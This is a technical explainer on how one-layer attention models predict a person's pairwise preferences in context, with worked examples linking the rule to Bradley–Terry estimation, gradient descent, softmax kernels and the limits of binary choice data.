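### A vote weighted by similarity

The formula is a vote in which each context pair contributes its label, multiplied by a score for how similar the pair is to the query pair. If U is the identity matrix, the score is the plain inner product of the two difference features. If U = diag(1, 4), meaning 1 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, differences in length count four times as much:

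| Pair | d | z | Score, U = identity | Vote | Score, U = diag(1, 4) | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | +1 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | 2 | −2 | 8 | −8 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | +1 | 3 | +3 | 9 | +9 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | +1 | −1 | −1 | −7 | −7 |
| Average | | | | 0.25 | | −1.25 |
| Probability | | | | 0.56 | | 0.22 |

When U is the identity matrix, the model predicts that the person will choose the longer answer with the extra example. Changing U to diag(1, 4) reverses this prediction, even though the four choices are the same.

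Even the choice of units can do this. If the developers measured length in units of 50 words instead of 100, every length difference would double, and the identity matrix would give the scores in the right half of the table. An untrained similarity score therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units, whereas training can adjust U to whatever units the developers chose.

The fourth pair has a negative score because its second answer is shorter than its first, while the query's second answer is longer. Under both matrices, this difference in length outweighs the shared extra example.

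Swapping the two answers in a context pair does not affect the prediction, because the difference feature and the label both change sign and their product stays the same. Swapping the query answers changes the sign of the score, so the probabilities for the two orders add up to one. The result for context pairs depends on labels of +1 and −1. Rysmakhanov and colleagues use 1 and 0 instead, so a pair in which the person rejected the second answer adds nothing to the score. In the example, this would remove the only direct evidence that the person dislikes length. When features are symmetric around zero, the 0/1 coding needs twice as many context pairs to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio.

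Softmax attention can lose this symmetry too. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, describe a softmax layer as taking a similar vote with weights that are always positive. If a pair enters as a difference feature with a separate label, reversing the pair flips the sign of its vote but can change only the size of its weight, so the two signs no longer cancel. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, give their softmax model the product of label and feature as a single input, which keeps the symmetry.

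### An estimate of the person's rewards

U and d_q are the same for every term in the sum, so the layer can average the context pairs first. The average of label times difference feature is the preference moment, μ = (1/N) Σ zₗdₗ. In the example,

μ = ¼[(1, 0) + (0, −1) + (1, 1) + (1, −1)] = (0.75, −0.25).

The rule then becomes σ(μᵀUd_q), which equals σ((Uᵀμ)ᵀd_q). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with Uᵀμ in place of the person's reward vector θ. The layer in effect estimates θ from the context and applies the estimate to the query pair.

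With the identity matrix, the estimate is (0.75, −0.25), so one worked example offsets 300 extra words. With diag(1, 4), the estimate is (0.75, −1), and one example offsets 75 extra words. In the query pair, one answer has one more example and 200 more words than the other, so the first estimate favors the longer answer and the second favors the shorter one. The second estimate also gets the third context pair slightly wrong, giving the answer the person chose a probability of 0.44.

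The rule amounts to a single reward vector, so it can score one answer at a time, and its predictions for a given person never form a cycle. Using a single vector also means that a one-layer transformer can in general only approximate the ideal Bayesian prediction, which need not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The rule also reduces the context to μ, which has one number per feature, so contexts with the same μ lead to the same predictions. If the person repeated the same four choices, μ and the probability of 0.56 would not change, although eight consistent choices are stronger evidence than four.

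### One step of gradient descent

The same estimate comes out of a familiar fitting procedure. To fit a reward vector to the context pairs, a statistician would minimise the Bradley–Terry loss

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(zₗ dₗᵀθ).

Its gradient is −(1/N) Σ [1 − σ(zₗdₗᵀθ)] zₗdₗ. The factor in square brackets is the probability that the current θ gives to the option the person did not choose. At θ = 0 this factor is ½ for every pair, so the gradient is −μ/2.

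Gradient descent moves θ against the gradient. In its preconditioned form, a matrix P multiplies the gradient, so the step can be longer in some directions than in others. One step from zero gives

θ = 0 − P(−μ/2) = Pμ/2,

which equals Uᵀμ when P = 2Uᵀ. If U is the identity matrix, this is an ordinary gradient step of size 2.

In the example, the loss at zero is 0.69. The step with the identity matrix lowers it to 0.44, and the step with diag(1, 4) lowers it to 0.42. The two estimates fit the four choices about equally well, so the context gives little reason to prefer either, and the model has to learn which to prefer from training.

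von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, introduced this account of linear attention for regression. They built a layer that performs one gradient step, then trained a layer from scratch and found that its predictions were nearly identical. After correcting for scale, the weights matched too. Dragutinović and colleagues extended the construction to classification with log loss, and also found that trained layers behave much like a gradient step. These experiments matter for layers that training could have shaped differently. For the restricted layer of Sun and colleagues, the match follows from the algebra whatever value U takes.

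However, Frei and Vardi (2024) point out in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context* that the same rule is also one preconditioned step on the squared loss. The squared loss ½(z − dᵀθ)² has gradient −μ at zero, which differs from the Bradley–Terry gradient only by a factor of two. The rule therefore does not establish that the layer fits a Bradley–Terry model.

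The two losses would give different updates at a second step, which would also change how much each pair counts. After the first step to (0.75, −0.25), the factors in square brackets are 0.32, 0.44, 0.38 and 0.27, so the second pair, which the estimate predicts worst, would count most, a correction that a single layer cannot make.

Zhang and Cao show that each layer of their softmax transformer takes one rescaled gradient step, and that with enough layers the estimate approaches the direction that separates the person's choices by the widest margin. For the four choices here, that direction is (2, −1), which makes one worked example worth exactly 200 words. The two query answers therefore tie, which is why a change in U can so easily reverse the prediction.

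### Why training has a single solution

Sun and colleagues train U by minimising the expected log loss on query pairs, averaged over people in the training population. Their Theorem 1 shows that this problem has exactly one solution. It compares the loss for contexts of N pairs with the loss for unlimited contexts, in which μ has settled at its limit μ∞ for each person. The theorem needs three conditions, and the setup also assumes that difference features are independent of the person's reward vector:

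1. Difference features vary in every direction, and the vectors μ∞ of the people in the training population together cover every direction. Formally, the average of ddᵀ and the average of μ∞μ∞ᵀ both have full rank.
2. No difference feature is longer than some bound B.
3. The search covers only matrices whose size is at most R, where size means the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Under these conditions, both losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount. Each therefore has one minimiser and no other low point where training could get stuck. The two losses differ by at most R²B⁴/(2N), and the distance between their minimisers also shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

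The loss is convex because the score μᵀUd_q is linear in U. The score is a weighted sum of products of one entry of μ and one entry of d_q, with the entries of U as the weights. Training U is therefore ordinary logistic regression on these products, which always has a convex log loss. The first condition makes the products vary in every direction, so no change to U leaves all the scores the same. The other two conditions keep the scores between −RB² and RB². The sigmoid's slope stays above a positive minimum in that range, which gives the minimum curvature.

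To derive the 1/N rate, Sun and colleagues treat μ as μ∞ plus a random error. This error is typically of order 1/√N in a single prompt, but it averages to zero across prompts. The first-order term in a Taylor expansion of the loss therefore disappears, leaving only the second-order effect, which is proportional to the squared error and hence to 1/N. The same argument applies to the gradient, and strong convexity then guarantees that losses with similar gradients have minimisers close together.

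The rate is informative only for fairly long contexts. In the four-choice example, B is at least √5 and the identity matrix has size √2, so the bound on the difference between the losses is at least 25/N. Always predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, so the bound is not very informative below about 36 context pairs. Actual convergence may be much faster, but the theorem does not show that a model trained on four pairs per prompt ends up close to the long-context solution.

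The theorem also assumes an unlimited number of training prompts. With a limited number, some matrix U may predict every training query correctly. Scaling up that U then keeps lowering the loss, so there is no finite minimiser without a bound like R. Frei and Vardi note that in this case gradient descent converges to a direction for U but not to a size. Rysmakhanov and colleagues calculated that, for Gaussian features, a finite minimiser requires more than about two training prompts per trained parameter, and more still when preferences are stronger or contexts are longer. With 100 features, that is over 20,000 prompts, each from a different person. Their derivation is partly heuristic, but simulations agree closely with it.

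The trained rule also has two sources of random error. One is noise in μ, which falls as the new person supplies more choices. The other is distortion in U from having too few training prompts, and it falls roughly in inverse proportion to their number. More training prompts make the predictions less noisy but do not always improve calibration, because the model can go from underconfident to overconfident.

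### Earlier results on regression and classification

The rule was derived for linear regression before it was applied to preferences. In linear regression, each label is exactly y = wᵀx, where x is the input and w is the vector the model must infer. Over a long context, the average of yx approaches Λw, where Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Multiplying that limit by Λ⁻¹ gives w exactly. Ahn and colleagues proved that the best one-layer transformer multiplies the average by a matrix U that is close to Λ⁻¹, with a correction for short contexts. For k uncorrelated features with variance one, the best U is the identity matrix divided by 1 + (k + 1)/N, where N is the number of examples in each training prompt. With two features, the estimate is 57% of the plain average when the layer trains on four examples per prompt, and 97% when it trains on a hundred.

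Their result identifies the best layer but does not show that training finds it. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that gradient descent finds it if the steps are very small and the starting point is suitable. Their proof was harder than the corresponding part of Theorem 1 because they trained both W_V and W_KQ. The prediction depends on the product of the two, which makes the loss non-convex. Sun and colleagues avoid this non-convexity by fixing W_V, so the strong convexity in their theorem is partly a result of their simplifications.

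Shen and colleagues come closest to the preference setting. They use the same restricted matrices, labels of +1 and −1, a sigmoid output and log loss. Each label shows which of two Gaussian clouds an input came from. The loss again has a unique minimiser, 2(Λ⁻¹ + G), where Λ is the covariance of each cloud and G is an error of order 1/N. Every step of gradient descent reduces the distance to this minimiser by at least a constant factor. As contexts grow longer in both training and use, the predictions approach the true probabilities.

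In both earlier tasks, the average of label times feature approaches a linear function of the quantity the model needs, which is w in regression and the difference between the two cloud centres in classification. One fixed matrix can therefore convert the average into the right answer for every task. This doesn't hold for preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the expected label for a pair is tanh(dᵀθ/2), so μ∞ is the average of tanh(dᵀθ/2)d, which is not linear in θ. Sun and colleagues don't need to assume Gaussian features, but they have no formula for the best U, and even the best U can give wrong predictions for some people, no matter how many choices those people supply.

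## In what sense is attention a learned measure of similarity or reward?

The attention matrix U can be read as part of either a similarity measure or a reward, depending on how one groups the terms of the one-layer rule, σ(μᵀUd_q). For a single context pair, the score dₗᵀUd_q measures how much the choice in pair l affects the prediction for the query pair, so U measures similarity between comparisons. For all the context pairs together, U turns the preference moment μ into Uᵀμ, a list of feature weights that the rule uses in place of the person's reward vector θ.

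Multiplying the similarity score dₗᵀUd_q by the choice label zₗ gives the reward gap on the query pair that one choice implies. The predicted gap is the average of these products over the context pairs. The score alone is not a reward, because it is the same whichever option the person chose. Since U is the same for everyone, it can't hold any one person's tastes, only information about how options usually differ and how tastes vary across the training population.

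### The best U for long contexts

U has to correct a distortion in μ. Let Σ be the average of ddᵀ. If the two options come in random order, Σ is the covariance matrix of the difference features. When preferences are weak, the expected label tanh(dᵀθ/2) is close to dᵀθ/2, so μ is close to Σθ/2 over a long context.

Suppose Σ = diag(4, 1), so options typically differ by 2 on the first feature and by 1 on the second. A person with θ = (0.1, 0.1) cares equally about a unit of each, but their μ is about (0.2, 0.05). The first entry is four times the second because the first feature's larger differences affect the person's choices more, and the average then multiplies each label by those larger differences. Multiplying μ by U = 2Σ⁻¹ = diag(0.5, 2) reverses both effects and recovers (0.1, 0.1).

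The inverse covariance also separates features that tend to occur together. Suppose answers with more worked examples tend to be longer, so that the number of examples and the length, each with variance 1, have a correlation of 0.5. A person who cares only about examples, with θ = (0.2, 0), then has μ ≈ (0.1, 0.05), as if they also liked length. The matrix 2Σ⁻¹ has 2.67 on the diagonal and −1.33 elsewhere, and multiplying μ by it recovers (0.2, 0). Because of the negative entries, when someone picks an answer with an extra example and no extra length, the choice counts against a longer answer in the query pair. This offsets choices in which the preferred answer had more examples and was also longer.

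Theorem 3 of Sun and colleagues makes the inverse covariance exact by replacing the labels with numbers proportional to the strength of each preference, which they derive from response times. Each context pair then carries the value 2dᵀθ, and the model has to predict 2d_qᵀθ for the query pair. The average of value times difference feature approaches 2Σθ, so the squared-error loss becomes

2 E[(θᵀ(ΣU − I)d_q)²].

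This is zero when ΣU = I. If the difference features and the reward vectors both vary in every direction, U = Σ⁻¹ is the only minimiser. The factor of 2 from the weak-preference case is missing because the context values and the target now have the same scale. The best matrix also no longer depends on which tastes are common in the training population. For shorter contexts, Sun and colleagues bound the distance between the trained matrix and Σ⁻¹ by a term of order 1/√N + 1/√K, where K is the number of people of the same type whose answers they average.

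With ordinary binary labels, the factor of 2 is right only for weak preferences. The classification result of Rysmakhanov and colleagues also covers stronger ones, provided that the features are independent, Gaussian and of variance one, and that all reward vectors have the same length β and point in every direction equally often. With labels of +1 and −1, unlimited training prompts and long contexts, their solution amounts to

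U = I / (2E[σ′(βg)]),

where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid and g is a standard Gaussian number. The multiple of the identity matrix is 2 when β is close to zero, 2.4 when β = 1, and 4.4 when β = 3. It rises because a label cannot exceed 1 in size. Once someone nearly always picks the option they prefer, caring more about it hardly changes their choices, so μ grows more slowly than θ and U has to make up the difference.

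U also depends on the options seen in training. If the new context pairs differ equally on both features, the person with θ = (0.1, 0.1) has μ ≈ (0.05, 0.05). The matrix diag(0.5, 2) turns this into (0.025, 0.1), so the second feature wrongly appears four times as important as the first. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that a linear layer trained on regression fails in this way. Training on prompts with many different covariances did not fix the problem, though larger softmax transformers did better in their experiments.

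### When the score is an inner product

The score is an inner product if U is symmetric and positive definite. Symmetric means that swapping the two comparisons doesn't change the score, and positive definite means that any nonzero difference feature has a positive score with itself. U then also defines a distance between difference features a and b, √((a − b)ᵀU(a − b)). When U = Σ⁻¹, this is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures differences relative to how much each coordinate usually varies. With Σ = diag(4, 1), a gap of 2 on the first coordinate counts the same as a gap of 1 on the second.

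Even a true inner product differs from everyday similarity, because it depends on the size of the vectors as well as their direction. If the query pair has difference feature d_q = (1, 0), a context pair with d = (5, 0) scores five times as high as one with d = (1, 0), which matches the query exactly. The score measures how much a choice contributes to the estimate.

The formulas for U so far are all symmetric and positive definite, but the architecture doesn't require either property. Sun and colleagues' Theorem 1 guarantees a single best matrix for binary labels, but not that the matrix is symmetric. Training on a limited number of prompts also adds random errors to the entries. If U had a negative eigenvalue, the model would predict for some comparisons that a person asked the same question again would change their mind.

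Symmetry is often undesirable in a language model, because a symmetric score records that two words belong together but not which one acts on the other. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) gives the example of "the river flooded the bank", which makes sense, and "the bank flooded the river", which does not. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) measured the symmetry of the combined query–key matrix in open models and found it higher in encoder-only models, where each word can attend to the words on both sides, than in decoder-only models, which attend only to earlier text. Most chatbots are decoder-only. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett cite evidence that the matrix is close to a multiple of the identity in some vision transformers, so the inner-product description fits some trained models much better than others. For language models, calling attention a learned "metric"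 is usually imprecise.

### How short contexts and the training population change U

Over a short context, μ is noisy, and the best U shrinks the estimate to limit the effect of the noise. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved an exact formula for linear regression with Gaussian features and true weights that point in every direction equally often. For training prompts of N examples,

U = [(1 + 1/N)Σ + (tr Σ/N)I]⁻¹,

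where tr Σ is the sum of the features' variances. With Σ = diag(4, 1) and N = 10, the matrix in brackets is diag(4.9, 1.6), so U is about diag(0.20, 0.63) instead of diag(0.25, 1). The second feature loses more because it varies less between options, which makes its weight harder to estimate.

More examples at test time do not remove this bias. If the true weights are (1, 1), the layer trained on ten-example prompts estimates (0.82, 0.63) even when the test prompt is unlimited in length. In the error bound of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, one term falls as 1/M, where M is the length of the test prompt, and another falls as 1/N², where N is the length of the training prompts. This is a reason to train on long histories if developers expect long ones in use.

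The regression formula understates the problem for preferences, because regression labels without noise carry much more information than choices. For weak preferences, the log loss is, apart from a constant, one eighth of the squared difference between the score and d_qᵀθ. The best U is then a least-squares solution. Let H be the average of θθᵀ over the training population, so its diagonal shows how strongly people care about each feature and its other entries show which tastes go together. The average of μμᵀ is (1 − 1/N)ΣHΣ/4 plus a noise term Σ/N, and solving for U gives

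U = 2[(1 − 1/N)Σ + (4/N)H⁻¹]⁻¹.

As N grows, U approaches 2Σ⁻¹, but when preferences are weak it does so too slowly for ordinary prompts to get close. With Σ = diag(4, 1) again and a population whose weights are typically about 0.1 in size and unrelated to each other, H = diag(0.01, 0.01) and the limit is diag(0.5, 2). At N = 10 the best matrix is about diag(0.046, 0.049), which keeps every prediction close to 0.5 and barely corrects for the different variances. At N = 1,000 it is still only diag(0.45, 1.43).

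The formula closely matches a Bayesian estimate. If reward vectors are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance H, then H⁻¹ is the information available before any choices are observed, and each choice adds about ddᵀ/4. The layer uses the average Σ, whereas a full Bayesian calculation would use the particular pairs in the context.

With a single context pair, the formula reduces to U = H/2, so the score is half the population average of (dₗᵀθ)(d_qᵀθ), the product of a person's reward gaps on the two pairs. Two comparisons are similar in this sense if people who prefer the second option in one tend to prefer the second option in the other.

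A context pair can inform a query even if the two share no feature. Suppose answers vary in length and in their use of worked examples, and these two features are uncorrelated, each with variance 1. Suppose also that people who like worked examples tend to like long answers, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two tastes. Given one context pair, a choice about worked examples then counts 80% as much towards a query about length as a choice about length would. If typical weights are again about 0.1, this falls to 73% with a hundred context pairs and 8% with ten thousand, as direct evidence about length becomes more important. U therefore mostly reflects which tastes go together when there are few context pairs, and how options differ when there are very many.

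### Softmax attention as a vote among nearby pairs

Softmax attention also takes a weighted vote, but multiplying U by three concentrates more of the weight on the context pairs with the highest scores. In linear attention, the same change triples every vote, so the prediction becomes more confident while the pairs' relative weights stay the same.

The four choices used earlier to illustrate the one-layer rule show the effect. Their difference features are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), their labels are +1, −1, +1 and +1, and the query pair has d_q = (1, 2). Let v be the weighted average of the labels and (1 + v)/2 the predicted probability of the second option:

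| U | Weight on pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × identity | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Identity | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 3 × identity | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

With the smallest matrix, the model's prediction is close to the average of all four labels, and with the largest it is close to the third label. Statisticians call this kind of predictor a Nadaraya–Watson estimator, and they call the function that turns closeness into weight a kernel.

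Softmax attention's sensitivity to the order of the two options can be severe. If the developers swap the options in the second pair, it becomes (0, −1) with label +1. All four labels are now +1, so v = 1 whatever the weights, and the evidence against length has disappeared. Entering every pair in both orders solves this. If sₗ is the score of pair l, the output becomes

v = Σ zₗ sinh(sₗ) / Σ cosh(sₗ).

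For small scores, sinh(s) is close to s and cosh(s) is close to 1, so v is approximately the average of zₗsₗ, which is the vote in linear attention. For large scores, the pair whose score is largest in absolute value determines the prediction, as in nearest-neighbour prediction.

Collins, Parulekar and colleagues worked out how wide the neighbourhood should be for regression in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*. Widening it averages over more noisy labels but includes examples where the function has a different value. In their simplified derivation, the error from width is proportional to L²/w and the error from noise to w^(k/2)s²/n, where w is the size of the attention matrix, L is how steeply the functions can change, k is the number of features, s² is the noise variance and n is the number of examples. The total error is smallest when w is proportional to (nL²/s²)^(2/(k+2)). With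 two features, four times as many examples double w and shrink the radius of the neighbourhood by about 30%. Their full theorem gives upper and lower bounds on w rather than an exact rate.

Collins and colleagues' experiments with five features agreed with this. The trained matrix grew when the functions were steeper or there were more examples, and grew more slowly when the labels were noisier. A layer trained on one family of functions did about as well on another family with the same steepness. A layer trained on cosine functions ten times too steep or too flat made much worse predictions on cosines of the right steepness. Collins and colleagues also proved that linear attention cannot adjust in this way, because scaling its matrix leaves the relative weights unchanged.

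Softmax attention can also learn which features to ignore. When every training function is linear and depends only on the same few directions in feature space, the best matrix compares examples along those directions alone. This would help predict preferences if, for example, answers differed in many ways that people didn't care about. But Collins and colleagues proved this only for labels without noise or for contexts of two examples. They also searched only among symmetric matrices, so the result is not evidence that training produces a symmetric matrix. The resulting matrix is not positive definite, because two examples that differ only in the ignored directions have a distance of zero.

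A prompt can contain groups of examples that differ in their relevance to the query. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, studied very long prompts whose inputs come from several Gaussian clusters. Linear attention weights each cluster by its share of the prompt, whereas softmax attention changes the weights with the query. With two equally common clusters centred on +1 and −1, equal variances and an attention matrix of 1, softmax attention gives the first cluster 88% of the weight for a query at +1.

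This selectivity makes no difference to some tasks. Gabet and colleagues showed that a softmax layer can exactly represent the best classifier for two Gaussian clouds with the same covariance, a task with a linear solution. But selectivity matters for removing noise from points in several clusters, because the model has to identify each point's cluster. Two softmax attention heads (attention units that run in parallel) can remove the noise optimally, while linear attention cannot with any number of heads.

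People's tastes can similarly vary by topic. Someone may want short recipes but long explanations of code, and softmax attention could give recipe choices more weight when the query is about a recipe. The one-layer preference model cannot do this, because both answers respond to the same question, so any feature of the question cancels out of d. To do so, its attention score would need to include features of the question.

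### Nearest-neighbour prediction

When a softmax layer puts nearly all its attention on the closest example, it copies that example's label. *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent can find this rule for binary classification. The inputs are placed at random on a sphere, where a larger inner product means a smaller distance. From a suitable starting point, training makes the attention matrix a growing multiple of the identity, and the loss falls to zero. The layer still follows the rule on new distributions of points on the sphere, except where two examples with opposite labels are almost equally close to the query.

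In the basic version of the setup, labels are random and unrelated to the inputs, and the correct answer is defined as the label of the nearest example. The proof therefore shows that a layer can learn to copy the nearest example's label when its training targets follow that rule. Training on real choices might not lead to the same rule, because choices are noisy. Suppose a person favours the same option on the query pair and its nearest neighbour, choosing it with probability 0.8 each time. Copying the neighbour is then right 68% of the time, a majority vote of three such neighbours is right 74% of the time, and always predicting the likelier option is right 80% of the time.

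Voting among exactly K neighbours turns out to be harder than copying one. Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction*, proved that for odd K from 3 up to two less than the number of examples, any one-layer softmax transformer that answers directly gets some inputs wrong, even when the distances are clearly different. The same architecture succeeds if it first generates K − 1 intermediate steps:

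1. It finds the nearest example, adds its label to a running total and records its position.
2. The recorded position lowers that example's score, so the next step selects the next nearest.
3. After K labels, the sign of the total is the majority vote.

On a sphere of radius one, inner products lie between −1 and 1, so a penalty of 2 is enough to rank a used example below all the unused ones. Gradient descent finds this ratio of penalty to similarity score, although Wu and Cao supervise only the first step. Their impossibility result concerns an exact vote with equal weights. A softmax layer with a moderate attention matrix can still average several noisy choices without intermediate steps, by giving closer ones more weight.

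Li, Duan and Liang (2025), in *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, proved a related result for regression. During training, attention to examples that match the query rises quickly and then approaches one, while attention to the others falls more slowly. Their inputs come from a fixed set of feature vectors, so a long prompt usually contains an exact match for the query. A person's past choices rarely include the same comparison, so a preference model needs to generalise between different comparisons. These results about softmax attention show what a layer can learn, but none comes from preference data, so experiments are still needed to find which past comparisons should count as similar when predicting human choices.

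### What attention weights in a language model can show

Attention weights show which positions in a prompt a head draws on. In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) gave a language model sentences to classify with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar", so it had to learn their meanings from the examples. Intervening on 1% of the heads cut accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. In those heads, the vectors at the label positions held much of the information about the labels, and predictions moved from "foo" to "bar" as attention shifted between the two labels.

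Yu and Ananiadou propose that the query and key matrices of these heads compute a learned similarity, while the value matrices extract the labels, the same division as in the one-layer rule. The intervention is good evidence that the heads matter for classification, but the idea that they compute similarity is a hypothesis. It did lead to two methods that reduced the model's bias towards common labels by 22% and towards recent ones by 17%. The same heads may or may not handle preference pairs.

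Attention weights are a poor guide to which past choices decided a prediction, for three reasons. A large weight on a context pair does not show which option the pair favoured, because that depends on the value vector and on what later layers do with it. After the first layer, the vector at one position can also contain information from earlier positions, so attention to the third context pair may pass on information about the first. Different attention patterns can also produce the same predictions. In one family of optimal solutions to the classification task of Gabet and colleagues, attention can favour either cloud because the rest of the layer cancels the effect.

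In the one-layer linear model, each context pair contributes exactly zₗdₗᵀUd_q/N to the score, and the prediction is the sum of these contributions. In a full language model, researchers have to estimate a pair's contribution by changing or removing the pair and measuring how the prediction changes.

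## Why can the one-layer rule misjudge a person unlike those it was trained on?

The one-layer rule applies the same attention matrix U to everyone, but the right matrix depends on how strong a person's preferences are. The long-context preference moment μ, the average of tanh(dᵀθ/2)d, grows in proportion to θ only while preferences are weak and then levels off, and no fixed matrix can correct for this at every preference strength. Training finds the matrix that works best on average, so people with unusually strong or weak preferences get the wrong probabilities however many choices they supply.

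Sun and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that, for some distributions of difference features and reward vectors, the model's probabilities for some person never converge to the true ones, even with unlimited training and context. That person may even belong to the training population. One example is enough to prove the theorem, so it doesn't show that such failures are typical. The argument that they are typical is informal and rests on the curve in μ.

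### A worked case with one feature

In the example that proves the theorem, the two options always differ by one unit in a single feature, so d is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then μ = tanh(θ/2), and the model predicts a reward gap of U tanh(θ/2), while the true gap is θ. The prediction is correct only if U equals θ/tanh(θ/2), which is 2.04 for θ = 0.5, 2.63 for θ = 2 and 6.03 for θ = 6.

Suppose θ follows the standard logistic distribution in the training population. This is a bell-shaped distribution under which σ(θ), the probability that a person picks the option with more of the feature, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The moment m = tanh(θ/2) is then uniform between −1 and 1. Setting the slope of the expected log loss to zero gives

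E[m tanh(mU/2)] = E[m²] = 1/3,

and the solution is U ≈ 2.60. One line of the published proof has a stray factor of one half, which would double U to 5.2, but the theorem holds either way. With U = 2.60 and a long context, the predictions are:

| θ | True probability | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
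| 6 | 0.998 | 0.93 |

The model is slightly overconfident about the three quarters of the population whose θ is below about 1.95 in absolute value, and underconfident about the rest. Its predictions never exceed 0.931 because μ never exceeds 1. Someone with θ = 6 picks their preferred option about 400 times as often as the other, but the model predicts a ratio of 13. Only about one person in 200 has preferences this strong, so they have little influence on training.

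The model still predicts the right choice in every row, because U tanh(θ/2) has the same sign as θ. That is enough for an assistant that only has to pick the better answer. But one that asks the user to confirm whenever it is less than 95% sure would keep asking the person with θ = 6 indefinitely.

### When the predicted choice is wrong too

With several features, the estimate Uᵀμ can have the wrong length, which affects only the model's confidence, or the wrong direction. If the direction is wrong, the model misjudges how the person weighs one feature against another, which can reverse its predicted choices.

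If the difference features are Gaussian with mean zero, Σ⁻¹μ points in the same direction as the person's reward vector θ. Integration by parts gives μ = cΣθ, where c is the average slope of tanh(t/2) over the reward gaps t that the person encounters, so Σ⁻¹μ = cθ. Because c falls as preferences get stronger, a model trained on one population underestimates the length of θ for people with stronger preferences. With features of variance one, a model trained on people whose reward vectors have length 1 would estimate a length of about 1.6 for someone whose vector has length 3. On a query pair with a true reward gap of 3, it would predict a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.95 that the person prefers the higher-reward option.

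The same result appears in signal processing, where engineers reconstruct a signal from measurements that each record a single bit. In *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression*, Plan and Vershynin (2012) look for the vector with the largest inner product with the sum of each label times its feature vector, which is N times μ. With Gaussian features this recovers the direction of θ, and they extend the result to correlated features. Their method doesn't require knowing how reward gaps translate into choice probabilities, so the direction would be right even for people who don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as their choices correlate positively with their reward gaps. If only s of n features matter to the person, the number of choices needed grows roughly as s log(2n/s) instead of n. The one-layer rule doesn't achieve this reduction, because its fixed matrix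 can't search for the few features that matter to a person.

Plan and Vershynin also point out that the length of θ becomes impossible to recover as preferences grow very strong, because choices become deterministic and no longer show how strong the preferences are. For features with variance one, the length of μ approaches √(2/π), or about 0.80. With some discrete features, deterministic choices do not reveal the direction of θ either.

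The one-layer rule can produce a wrong direction when features are non-Gaussian, even if choices are noisy. Suppose answers differ in how many worked examples they contain and how many sources they cite. In 60% of comparisons, one answer has an extra example. In another 30%, one answer has an extra example and five extra sources. In the remaining 10%, one answer has an extra source and the other an extra example. People in the training population have weak preferences, so the trained matrix is close to 2Σ⁻¹.

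A new person has θ = (2, 4), so a source is worth two examples to them. Over a long context their moment is (0.68, 1.58), which the model turns into an estimate of (1.05, 0.22). Under this estimate, an example is worth nearly five sources. The person picks an extra source over an extra example with probability 0.88, but the model predicts 0.30. The error comes from the comparisons with five extra sources. The person's reward gap there is 22, but the label can't exceed 1, so the rule assigns little value to each source.

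### Do binary choices contain enough information?

Sun and colleagues write that adapting to new people from binary labels is "fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformer architectures and unlimited data". Theorem 2 covers only a single layer of linear attention, and their stronger claim is false under their own assumptions.

Take two people with reward vectors θ and θ′, and let a = dᵀθ and b = dᵀθ′ be their reward gaps on the same pair. Because tanh always increases, the product

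[tanh(a/2) − tanh(b/2)] × (a − b)

is positive unless a = b. Averaging it over all pairs gives (μ(θ) − μ(θ′))ᵀ(θ − θ′), which is therefore positive unless the two people have the same reward gap on every pair. If the difference features vary in every direction, as Theorem 1 already requires, this happens only when θ = θ′. Two people with different tastes therefore always have different moments, and μ determines θ. In more technical terms, μ is the gradient of the strictly convex function E[2 log cosh(dᵀθ/2)], and such a gradient never takes the same value twice.

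Under the Bradley–Terry model, people sometimes choose the option they like less, and how often they do so reveals the strength of their preference. Binary labels therefore carry more than the sign of dᵀθ. Sun and colleagues' description of them as recording only the sign would be true if people always chose the option they preferred. In the one-feature case, θ = log((1 + μ)/(1 − μ)). In general, logistic regression on the context pairs recovers θ. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives the large-sample distribution of this estimate, whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n choices. So the one-layer rule is limited by its linear step from μ to the prediction, and additional layers could in principle overcome this limit.

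With the same labels, an ideal Bayesian prediction can pass the one-layer rule's limit after only 13 choices. In the one-feature example, σ(θ) is uniform between 0 and 1, so after n choices, k of them for the option with more of the feature, the ideal probability that the next choice is also for that option is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If all 13 choices are for that option, this probability is 14/15, or 0.933, while the one-layer rule with U = 2.60 can never exceed 0.931.

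Even an expressive architecture may fail on unfamiliar people because its training included no contexts like theirs. A model trained only on weak preferences might extrapolate badly to strong ones. Training on a more varied population would fix this, and binary labels would be enough.

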